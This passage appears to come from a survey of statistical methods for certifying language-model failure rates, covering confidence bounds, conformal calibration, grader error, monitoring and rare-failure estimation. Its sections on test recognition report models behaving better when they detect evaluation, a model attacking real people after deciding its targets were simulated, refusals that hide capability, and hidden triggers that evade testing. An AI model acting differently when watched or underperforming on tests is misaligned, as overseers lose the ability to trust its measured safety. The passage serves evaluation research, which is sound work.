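Every bound so far refers to a distribution, and for a chat assistant someone has to construct it. Chaudhary and colleagues designed the programming language Lumos for this purpose. The user stores possible scenarios in a graph, which consists of nodes joined by edges. The program picks random pieces of the graph, turns them into prompts with templates, and sends each prompt to the model. It draws the prompts independently, so the Clopper–Pearson formula applies to the results.

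One example concerns conversations in which a user asks for harmful information over several turns. Each conversation is a random path through a graph whose nodes are harmful questions and whose edges connect questions with similar meanings, so it moves naturally between related questions. A conversation fails if the model gives a harmful answer at any turn. Each conversation counts as one test, which deals with the dependence between turns.

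The first guarantees from this kind of testing are mostly unfavorable. For driving scenes with a right turn in the rain, Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, an Alibaba model that reads images and text, gave safe answers at most 10% of the time. For a smaller text model, Qwen-3 4B, they found at 95% confidence that it had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information. They chose the prompts in the second case to provoke leaks, so 24% is not the rate ordinary users would see. Both figures depend on the graph, the templates and the weights that the programmer chose. Writing these down as a program lets a critic inspect the distribution, change it and run the test again.

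### Conformal calibration

A failure rate describes the system as a whole, but a user wants to know whether to trust a particular answer. Conformal calibration attaches a guarantee to a set of candidate answers. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) applies it to language models using only black-box access.

1. Collect n questions for which someone can recognise an acceptable answer. Ask the model each question several times, for example ten.
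2. Group answers that mean the same thing and rank the groups by frequency. The question's score is the rank of the first acceptable answer, so the score is 1 if the most common answer is acceptable.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (n+1)(1−α) rounded up. Call this score M.
4. For a new question, sample and rank the answers in the same way and return the top M.

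Suppose there are 99 calibration questions and α is 10%, so k = 90. If 85 questions have a score of 1, eight have a score of 2 and the rest have higher scores, the 90th lowest score is 2. The method then returns the two most common answers to every new question.

The proof needs only exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new question is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If all 100 scores are different, the new question's score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions. With probability 90% it is among the lowest 90, and then the returned set contains an acceptable answer. Ties can only raise the probability. The argument does not depend on how good the model is, since a poor model will have a larger M.

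Sometimes none of the ten samples is acceptable, so Mouzouni adds a last place to each ranking for "none of these". The guarantee is then that, with probability at least 1−α, the set contains an acceptable answer or this warning. When M is 2, the warning can be nearly useless, because it flags every question on which all ten answers agree. The set for such a question consists of that answer and the warning.

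The 90% is an average over questions. Suppose nine questions in ten are about arithmetic and the tenth is about law, and the returned sets always contain an acceptable answer for arithmetic but never for law. The guarantee still holds, although nobody asking about law would get an acceptable answer. Calibrating each subject separately would expose the problem, but each subject would need its own labelled questions, and the result would still be an average within the subject. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give coverage below 90% for as long as the developer uses it.

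High coverage requires a large calibration set for the same reason that showing a low failure rate requires many tests. With n calibration examples, a useful threshold requires α to be at least 1/(n+1), so 99% coverage requires at least 99 examples. Mouzouni had 82 calibration problems for HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and so could not certify 99% coverage.

Mouzouni also reports a "reliability level", which is the number of calibration questions whose most common answer was acceptable, divided by n+1. It ranged from 66.5% for OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano on the exam questions in MMLU to 96.8% for GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. This level is an estimate of accuracy, not a guarantee, and by Mouzouni's calculation it exceeds the true value for 40–47% of calibration sets. The guaranteed figures are the Clopper–Pearson lower limits, which were 1.5 to 8.5 points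 lower.

### One sample for many specifications

The evaluator may want to check the same 3,000 answers against several specifications. Each bound has a 5% chance of being false, so among many bounds some probably will be. The simplest correction divides α by the number of specifications. With 1,000 specifications, the bound for one with no observed violations rises only from 0.1% to about 0.33%. This correction requires a finite list of specifications, written before the evaluator sees the data.

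Blohm shows how to go further if the specifications belong to a limited class. Suppose the grader gives each answer a harm score and the evaluator wants to choose a safety threshold after looking at the results. Although there are infinitely many possible thresholds, if the highest score among 3,000 answers is 0.4, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of future answers will score above 0.4. Choosing the threshold afterwards doesn't weaken the guarantee here because the specifications are nested, meaning that any answer that exceeds a high threshold also exceeds every lower one.

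For other classes, Blohm uses ε-nets. Each specification has a set of inputs that violate it. A sample is an ε-net if it includes at least one input from every violation set whose probability is ε or more. Any specification in the class with no violations in the sample must then have a failure rate below ε, even if the evaluator thought of it after seeing the data. A random sample of size s is an ε-net with probability at least 1−δ if

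s ≥ (2/(ε ln 2)) · [ln(1/δ) + d ln(2s) − ln(1 − e^(−sε/8))].

Here d is the VC dimension of the class of violation sets, so it depends on the specifications, not on the system. As ε shrinks, the required number grows only slightly faster than 1/ε.

Blohm tested the idea on image classifiers with specifications of the form "when the classifier's confidence is at least κ, no change smaller than ρ alters its answer". Each pair of values for κ and ρ gives a separate specification, but the class of all these specifications has a VC dimension of only 2. For ε of about 0.36%, one sample of 21,294 images was enough for all of them. A single specification fixed in advance would have needed fewer than 1,500.

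On separate test images, the observed failure rates stayed within the predicted limits in 62 of 64 runs, and the other two exceeded them slightly. The networks were small, with at most about 270,000 weights. Blohm generated the samples by adding noise to a limited set of held-out images, so they were not independent draws from the world. The guarantee covers only specifications with no violations in the sample.

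### Testing again and stopping early

A 95% confidence level assumes that the evaluator fixed the procedure in advance. A system that fails 0.1% of the time, just above the bound for a clean record on 3,000 tests, has about a 5% chance of passing them all. If a developer runs the test 20 times on fresh prompts and reports only the best run, the chance of reporting a clean record rises to 64%. The same selection happens when a developer tests 20 different models and announces the one that passed.

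Dividing α by 20 corrects for this and doubles the reported bound to about 0.2%. If all 20 runs tested the same system, pooling them is better, because the 60,000 results would contain about 60 failures, enough to estimate the true rate well. Either correction requires the developer to disclose the number of runs.

A subtler error is to stop testing when the result looks good. To claim a failure rate of at most 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 tests with no failures, about 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two or 7,750 with three. Each plan is valid if the evaluator chooses it beforehand. But someone who starts with the first plan and moves to the next after each failure has four chances to make the claim. For a system just above the 0.1% limit, this raises the probability of a false claim from 5% to about 11%, and further extensions would raise it more.

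One remedy is to divide the 5% among the planned stopping points, for example 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second and so on. The first point then requires 3,688 clean tests instead of 2,995. Another is to use an "anytime-valid" method, whose error limit holds whenever the evaluator stops. Mouzouni tried one to reduce the number of samples needed to find a model's most common answer to a question. At 95% confidence it could never stop before the 53rd sample, so it saved no samples for a user who had planned to take ten.

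Repairs are harder to correct for because they change the system being tested. If a developer fixes each failure and tests again on the same prompts, those prompts are no longer a random sample, since the developer has adjusted the system to pass them. Littlewood and Strigini add that a bad repair can introduce a new fault of any severity. To be confident that it hasn't, the evaluator needs another long run without failures.

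Statisticians have used models of a program's whole history of failures and repairs to try to predict the reliability of its latest version. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as its programmers removed six bugs. They assumed that this trend would continue and that every repair would succeed. Even under these assumptions, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

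## When test conditions differ from use

The 0.1% limit from 3,000 clean answers applies to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. A weaker limit holds in real use if no prompt is much more common there than in testing.

### Different inputs

Let P(x) be the probability of input x in testing and Q(x) its probability in deployment, and suppose that Q(x) ≤ M·P(x) for every x. The failure rate in use is the sum of Q(x)v(x) over all inputs, where v(x) is again the probability of a violation on x. Replacing each Q(x) with M·P(x) can only make the sum larger, so

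Σ Q(x)v(x) ≤ M · Σ P(x)v(x).

The sum on the right is the failure rate in testing, so the failure rate in use is at most M times as high. With M = 50, a bound of 0.1% in testing becomes a bound of 5% in use.

Some systems reach this limit. Suppose 1% of test prompts and half of real prompts are about law, and the assistant fails on 10% of legal questions and on nothing else. Its failure rate is then 0.1% in testing and 5% in use. To support a 0.1% limit in use when M is 50, the evaluator would need a test bound of 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 test answers with no failures. For the hidden trigger that appeared in one test prompt in 20,000 and in half of real prompts, M is at least 10,000, so the limit on the failure rate is above 100% and provides no information.

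The evaluator usually can't determine M from tests alone, because M depends on Q and the test answers contain no information about Q. A log of real prompts is of limited help, because most long prompts appear in it only once and the evaluator can't estimate their probabilities by counting. Counting topics is easier, but it works only if the questions within a topic, such as law, are similar in the log and the test. If even one prompt can occur in use but never in testing, no finite M exists.

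A weaker assumption exempts some inputs, making up at most a share β of real use, from the limit M. The failure rate in use is then at most M times the test rate, plus β. With M = 50 and β = 1%, the 0.1% bound on the test rate becomes a 6% bound on the rate in use. But β also has to come from data about real use, and OpenAI notes that outside evaluators generally cannot see such data because user conversations are private.

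A developer with data from real use can test on it directly. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes taking recent conversations from a deployed model, removing identifying details, and replaying them with a new model. This keeps M close to 1 as long as people use the new model as they used the old one. OpenAI acknowledges that the method captures only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic.

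### A threshold moved to new questions

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) measured what can go wrong when a safeguard set on one group of questions is used on another. Eleven models with at most 14 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions and stated their confidence as a number. The system gave the model's answer if the stated confidence reached a threshold and otherwise passed the question to a person. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA.

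Shen looked for a threshold that would keep the error rate among the given answers below a limit, using 200 questions from each set and a Clopper–Pearson bound corrected for the number of thresholds tried. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set received a certificate with a limit of 20%, and none did with a limit of 10%. The small sample explains much of this. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance, a model that answered all 200 questions could make at most 12 errors and still be certified at the 10% limit. The best result came from Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, where about 8% of the given answers were wrong, or 16 in 200.

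When Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC to TruthfulQA, all five models exceeded the 20% error limit. Llama 3.1 8B exceeded it by 29.6 percentage points, so about half of its answers were wrong. That model had no certificate on ARC. Qwen2.5-7B had one but still exceeded the limit by 10.8 points.

The threshold failed because confidence did not fall with accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B answered 76% of the ARC questions correctly and 51% of the TruthfulQA ones, but its stated confidence stayed high, so the old threshold let through 96% of its answers. Rescaling the confidence numbers for the new questions did not help, because rescaling keeps the answers in the same order and the model was almost as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

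Shen also found that the correct option came first in all 817 questions of the TruthfulQA version used. A program that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. After Shen shuffled the options, the same program scored 24.8%.

### Systems that recognise a test

A model with fixed weights computes the same function in testing and in use, but its input can contain clues about whether it is being tested. If every test prompt contains such a clue and no real prompt does, M is infinite. If the model behaves well only when the clue is present, the clue's absence is a hidden trigger that occurs in every real prompt and in no test prompt. This is the worst case for the earlier two-assistant argument.

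Reported rates of test recognition have risen, although the studies count different things. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested in 10–15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1–3% for earlier models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, saw so much test awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

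Anthropic used tools that read Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge found that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic says little about which way those choices changed, or by how much. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

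Counting how often a model says it suspects a test can miss most of what the model represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They extracted a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair said the model was talking to a real user, and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. The researchers used this direction to score benchmark questions and real conversations. At the best layer of every model, a random benchmark question scored as more test-like than a random real conversation more than 70% of the time. Yet each model voiced no awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of its answers to a set of test questions.

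The two measures also disagreed about individual prompts. Their correlation was below 0.19 for every model and every layer, and for most models it was no higher than with a random direction. One possible reason is that the direction partly detects differences in style and subject between benchmark questions and real conversations. But the result shows that an evaluator cannot assume a model is unaware of a test just because it doesn't mention one.

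### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a guarantee only if it changes how often the model fails. The simplest way to check is to tell the model that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

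Another approach is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5. Experimenters weakened internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model voiced less awareness of being tested and misbehaved more. Weakening those features could also have made the model less wary of suspicious requests in general, which would itself raise misbehaviour. The talk also describes a separate study of scheming, in which researchers removed the test-aware parts of a model's written reasoning and covert behaviour increased.

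These results suggest that tests make models look safer than they are, but other results suggest the opposite. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The models that most often expressed a mistaken view of the evaluation's objective also had the largest gaps between evaluation and real use.

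A model can also use the belief that a situation is artificial to justify misbehaving. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulations. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

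The effect can also distort tests of ability. Ivanov quotes an evaluator who planted fake labels inside tasks given to GPT-5. The model refused more often when a task was labeled as a test of dangerous cyber capabilities, and it rarely mentioned the label in its final output. Counting completed tasks would therefore have underestimated what the model could do.

Since the effect differs between models and even changes direction, no general factor can correct for it. But we can calculate how much weaker the evidence from a clean record becomes in a bad case. Suppose a model recognises 96% of tests and never fails on those. Then only about 120 of the 3,000 clean answers are informative about real use. If those 120 prompts are otherwise a fair sample, the upper limit on the failure rate in use is about 2.5% instead of 0.1%. Test recognition doesn't weaken the evidence from observed failures in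 the same way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

Making tests more realistic reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. OpenAI reports that replaying real conversations seems to significantly reduce how often models recognize that they are being tested. But to find out whether a model still behaves differently in a replay than in real use, the evaluator needs data from real use, the same data that was needed to find M.

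### A grader that makes mistakes

Suppose now that the prompts are representative and the model behaves as it does in use, but the grader is imperfect. It flags a share t of violations and a share f of acceptable answers. If the true failure rate is p, the expected share of flagged answers is

f + (t − f)p.

A grader that misses 10% of violations and raises no false alarms has t = 0.9 and f = 0. If it flags none of 3,000 answers, the share it would flag is at most 0.1%. The misses raise the upper bound on the failure rate only slightly, from 0.1% to 0.1%/0.9, or about 0.11%.

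False alarms are a bigger problem. With f = 1%, a perfectly safe assistant would receive about 30 flags in 3,000 answers, and one that fails 0.1% of the time would receive about 33. Random variation is larger than this difference, so the flags alone aren't enough to tell the two assistants apart.

In practice the evaluator has to estimate t and f. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that allows for the uncertainty in those estimates. The test uses a small set of answers labelled by both people and the grader, and a large set labelled only by the grader. Let r be the failure rate that the evaluator wants to rule out.

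1. In the small set, count the n₁ violations and the n₀ acceptable answers according to the human labels. The shares of each that the grader flagged are the estimates of t and f.
2. Calculate r′ = f + (t − f)r, the share of answers the grader would flag if the failure rate were exactly r.
3. Subtract a margin for chance. At 95% confidence, with N answers in the large set, the threshold is

c = r′ − 1.645 · √[ r′(1−r′)/N + r²t(1−t)/n₁ + (1−r)²f(1−f)/n₀ ].

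4. Certify the system if the grader flags a smaller share of the large set than c.

The first term under the root accounts for chance in the large set, and the other two account for errors in the estimates of t and f.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a limit of r = 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 answers labelled by the grader. Suppose people find 20 violations among the 100 answers. The grader catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the other 80, so t = 0.9, f = 0.05 and r′ = 26.25%. The margin is about 4.1 points, so c is 22.1%. If the true failure rate is 20% and the estimates of t and f are accurate, the grader should flag about 22.0% of the 10,000 answers, which is just low enough for a certificate. The 100 human labels alone would not have been enough, because an exact test on them allows at most 17 violations and people found 20.

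Almost all of the margin comes from the small set. If the grader labelled a million answers instead of 10,000, c would rise only to 22.2%. If the evaluator knew t and f exactly, c would be 25.5%, and systems with failure rates up to about 24% could usually pass. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "oracle gap" and found it in every practical method they tried. In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and the safety of chat answers, their test beat direct human evaluation when the grader was good enough, as their theory predicted.

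Feng and colleagues' method was less powerful than variants of prediction-powered inference, which start from the grader's average verdict and correct it by the average difference between human and grader labels in the small set. They accept the lower power because their method shows how the grader errs, which helps an evaluator choose a better grader.

The formula relies on a normal approximation and can fail when the grader makes few errors on the small set. If the grader catches all 20 violations in that set and raises no false alarms, the last two terms are zero and the formula treats the grader as perfect. But a grader that misses 10% of violations would still catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

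The method also becomes impractical for strict limits. With r = 0.1% and f = 1%, the evaluator would need human labels on about 34,000 acceptable answers to give even a perfectly safe system a 50% chance of passing. It would be simpler to have people grade 2,995 answers directly.

For strict limits, having a person review every flagged answer is better because it removes the false alarms and leaves only the misses. If the grader catches 90 of 100 known violations, its true catch rate is at least 82.4%, with 97.5% confidence. If human reviewers then check every flagged answer in a set of 3,000 and find no real violations, the failure rate is at most about 0.15%, with 95% confidence overall.

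This calculation assumes that the 100 known violations resemble the ones the system would produce. A grader that catches 90% of violations in English might catch none in Welsh, and it would then report no violations for a system that fails only in Welsh. The catch rate depends on the system as well as the grader, so the evaluator has to measure it again for each new model.

### Changes after certification

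A certificate covers the version the evaluator tested. If an update changes the answers to at most a share d of prompts, it can raise the failure rate by at most d. At temperature zero, an evaluator can estimate d by comparing the two versions' answers. This needs no grader, so the evaluator can run millions of comparisons, and three million identical pairs limit d to one in a million. The method works for changes that should not affect the answers, such as a move to new hardware. A retrained model will word most answers differently, so d will be close to 1 and the evaluator has to repeat the original test on the new model.

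Developers also monitor systems in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. A random sample of logged conversations avoids two of the problems above, because the prompts come from real use and the model is not in a test. If a reliable grader finds no violations in 3,000 of them, the 0.1% limit holds again, but only for the version and period that produced the log, not for later use or updates.

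Monitoring also takes time to reveal a change, and it can measure the new failure rate only from failures that have already happened. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, and each day a grader that misses 10% of violations checks 300 random conversations. Even with no false alarms, the grader flagged at least one conversation on about one day in four before the update. After the update, it has a 93% chance of flagging at least one on the first day, but a single flag is only weak evidence of a change. By the end of that day, an assistant that answers a million requests a day has failed about 10,000 times.

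Developers can use what they learn from failures to improve later tests. After incidents with a new model for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's internal deployment, built evaluations from the observed failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. It found that improvements on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in production. But the evaluations do not give a failure rate, because they are not a random sample of use.

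If even one failure is unacceptable, a monitor has to block the action before it takes effect. The certificate must then cover the model and the monitor together. A monitor that stops 90% of violations cuts the failure rate to a tenth, but only if it stops that share of the violations this particular model produces. Developers often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning, and AISI warns that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

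## Estimating failures too rare to sample

Monitoring measures rare failures only after they happen. To estimate them before release, an evaluator has to account for two sources of rarity. Few prompts may cause a failure, and a prompt that causes one may do so only occasionally.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how often apparently safe prompts fail when repeated. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models and sampled 10,000 answers to each request. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most probable token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

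An automatic judge labeled each answer as harmful or acceptable. If it wrongly flags one acceptable answer in 10,000 on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 answers to a request that the model always handles safely. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole 74%, though, because the same judge flagged far fewer requests for Olmo-3-7B.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation and will usually miss failures much rarer than one in 10,000. Some researchers extrapolate from failures they can measure, but the estimate is accurate only if the trend continues to hold for rarer failures. Others add up the probabilities of individual answers, which gives bounds that are certain to hold, but only for one prompt at a time.

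### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Let v(x) again be the probability that the answer to prompt x violates the specification. A prompt that fails once in 10,000 tries and one that fails once in a billion will both almost certainly pass a single test, but measuring v(x) distinguishes them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such measurements from a small test to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in a much larger deployment.

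1. Measure v(x) for every test prompt and convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln v(x)), which rises as v(x) rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, record S(ψ), the share of test prompts that score at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. If the line is right, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Another tenfold increase in n shrinks it by a third again, to about 2.67, so the worst of 10,000 prompts is forecast to fail about once in 460 tries, and the worst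 of 100,000 about once in 60.

The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of the highest value in a large random sample tends, under fairly general conditions, towards one of three shapes. The line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution. If very high scores are more common than a Gumbel tail allows, the forecast will be too low, and if the scores have a ceiling, it will eventually be too high. Jones and colleagues justify their choice by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls in a regular way as training continues. They suggest that picking the worst of more and more prompts is a similar kind of optimisation. The analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel shape, but it does not prove that the shape is right.

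To test the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts as the test and 10,000 to 90,000 others as a simulated deployment. They did this with two of Anthropic's Claude models and the corresponding base models. In most of these experiments, a "failure" was one fixed harmful sentence, because they could calculate its probability in a single run of the model. A reworded version would not count as a failure, though it would be just as harmful.

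The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the true value, which is the dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a log-normal curve to all the test prompts underestimated it 72% of the time.

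Other versions of the experiment came closer to real use. In one, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a harmful keyword. The forecasts were right in three cases out of four about whether the worst prompt's failure probability would exceed 50%. In another, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error in the forecast probability of the worst choice was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no test prompt had made the bad choice more likely than not.

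The method fails if an assistant has a hidden trigger that the test misses. The safe and unsafe assistants described earlier have the same v(x) on every prompt outside the trigger set, so the method would produce the same forecast for both. The method works only if the prompts that cause the worst failures are more extreme versions of prompts in the test.

It also assumes that the test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, but attackers can change the deployment distribution by adapting their prompts to the model. If an evaluator draws 100 answers per prompt, most prompts with v(x) far below 1% will show no failures, and the evaluator may have fewer than ten usable scores. Because the line depends on only ten points, a different test set can give quite a different forecast, and Jones and colleagues provide no confidence limits. Their simulated deployments were at most three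 orders of magnitude larger than the tests, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion would go well beyond anything they checked.

### Sampling from a less safe model

Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a way to measure very small values of v(x) with fewer samples. The evaluator samples answers from a second model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then corrects the estimate for the difference between the two models.

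For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the tested model gives answer y, and q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it. Let h(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

v(x) = Σ p(y)h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y).

The sum on the right is an average over answers from the proposal, so the evaluator can estimate it by drawing k answers y₁, …, y_k from the proposal and calculating

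(1/k) Σ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ).

Suppose the tested model has only one harmful answer, with probability one in a million, and the proposal gives that answer half the time. Each harmful sample then has a weight of two in a million. About half the samples are harmful and the rest count as zero, so the average is close to one in a million, and a few dozen samples are enough to estimate it.

The evaluator needs token probabilities from both the tested model and the proposal model. The proposal model must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. Angell and colleagues create their proposal models by activation steering, which adds a vector to the tested model's activations to push it towards harmful answers. Steering requires white-box access, although they mention prompting and further training as alternatives.

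The method matched plain sampling's estimates using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, it could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison used 10,000 plain samples per request, so it cannot confirm estimates much below one in 10,000, where the method would be most useful.

An unlucky choice of proposal can make a dangerous system look safe. Suppose the tested model answers a harmful request openly with probability one in a million, and gives the same information inside a fictional story with probability one in 1,000. The proposal answers openly half the time but produces the story with probability only one in ten million. In 1,000 samples from the proposal, the evaluator sees about 500 open answers and has a 99.99% chance of seeing no story. Without the story, the estimated failure probability is about one in a million, a thousand times too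 low. Plain sampling would have been better, because 1,000 answers from the tested model would have had a 63% chance of including the story.

Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over many repetitions equals the true value. Here the average is right only because of rare, extreme estimates. About one run in 10,000 includes a story with a weight of 10,000, which raises the estimate to about 10, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Nearly all the other runs agree closely, so repeating the procedure a few times would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

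One safeguard is to take some samples from the tested model. If one answer in ten comes from it, no weight can exceed 10, and the evaluator can calculate a valid confidence limit. Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models' probabilities at every token. This keeps the weights finite, but a weight could still reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with an equal blend over 100 tokens. They also let the tested model take over after the first part of the answer. If it takes over after ten tokens, the largest possible weight falls to 1,024.

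An automatic search chooses the blend and the strength of the steering that should give stable estimates. But if none of the trial proposals produces a certain type of failure, that failure cannot influence the choice.

Even a perfect estimate covers only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording of a request could change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude. They applied extreme value theory to their estimates to predict the risk from unseen prompts, so those predictions again depend on an assumption about the tail.

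### From single tokens to whole answers

Research on this problem in language models began with a much simpler task. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always choose the most probable next token, and estimated how often inputs from a precisely defined distribution would lead to one particular rare token. They compared importance sampling, which searched for inputs that produce the token, with activation extrapolation, which extends a probability distribution beyond the sampled region. Importance sampling performed better. The Alignment Research Center sees such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including deceptive alignment (*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*).

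Later methods estimate failure rates for whole answers. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri extrapolate from blends of two models, the original Qwen 3 4B and a copy with the internal direction associated with refusing removed. At each token, they blend the raw scores that the two models give to every possible next token. They find that the logarithm of the rate at which the blend complies with a harmful request falls roughly linearly as the original's share grows. If the rate is 10% with equal shares and 1% when the original's share is 60%, the line predicts one in a million for the original alone.

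Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100, to see if it could identify which ones the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling. But the importance sampling used the altered model directly as the proposal, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues added. The test measured only whether the method ranked the requests correctly, so the predicted rates could all be ten times too low without affecting the score. Pernice and Aranguri warn that the straight-line trend is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

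*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only black-box access, whereas the previous methods need token probabilities or a modified model. It generates prompts by using another model's vocabulary to turn random vectors into tokens, so that a small change to a vector produces a related prompt. It then keeps the worst share of the prompts, for example a tenth, and makes small changes to these to collect more prompts that are at least as bad. It repeats this step until enough prompts pass the chosen threshold. If each stage keeps a tenth and half of the prompts pass after three stages, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one in 2,000.

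The method found extremely long answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open-weight models, and could estimate their probability with as few as 200 queries. Length suits the method because answers can get longer gradually, whereas a password that switches a model from safe to harmful behaviour causes no gradual change beforehand. Eshra and colleagues stress that their probabilities apply to an artificial distribution of prompts and do not estimate how often such long answers occur in real use.

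### Adding up the possible answers

An evaluator with access to token probabilities can get bounds that hold with certainty for a single prompt, without extrapolating. The possible answers form a tree. Its root is the empty answer, each branch adds one token, and each path from the root to an end-of-answer token is a complete answer. An answer's probability is again the product of its token probabilities. One forward pass (a single run of the model) gives the probabilities of all the branches from one point.

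Suppose a user asks an assistant for someone's private address. For simplicity, treat each phrase as one token.

1. The first forward pass shows that the answer begins with "Sorry" with probability 0.65 and with "Sure" with probability 0.25. Thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.10.
2. After "Sorry" the answer always ends. The grader accepts it, which confirms 0.65 of the probability as acceptable.
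3. After "Sure", the assistant asks for proof of identity with probability 0.8 and gives the address with probability 0.2. In both cases the answer then ends. This adds 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 to the acceptable total and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 to the violating total.

The evaluator has now confirmed 0.85 of the probability as acceptable and 0.05 as violating, and has not explored the other 0.10. The violation probability v(x) is therefore at least 0.05, if every unexplored answer is acceptable, and at most 0.15, if every one is a violation.

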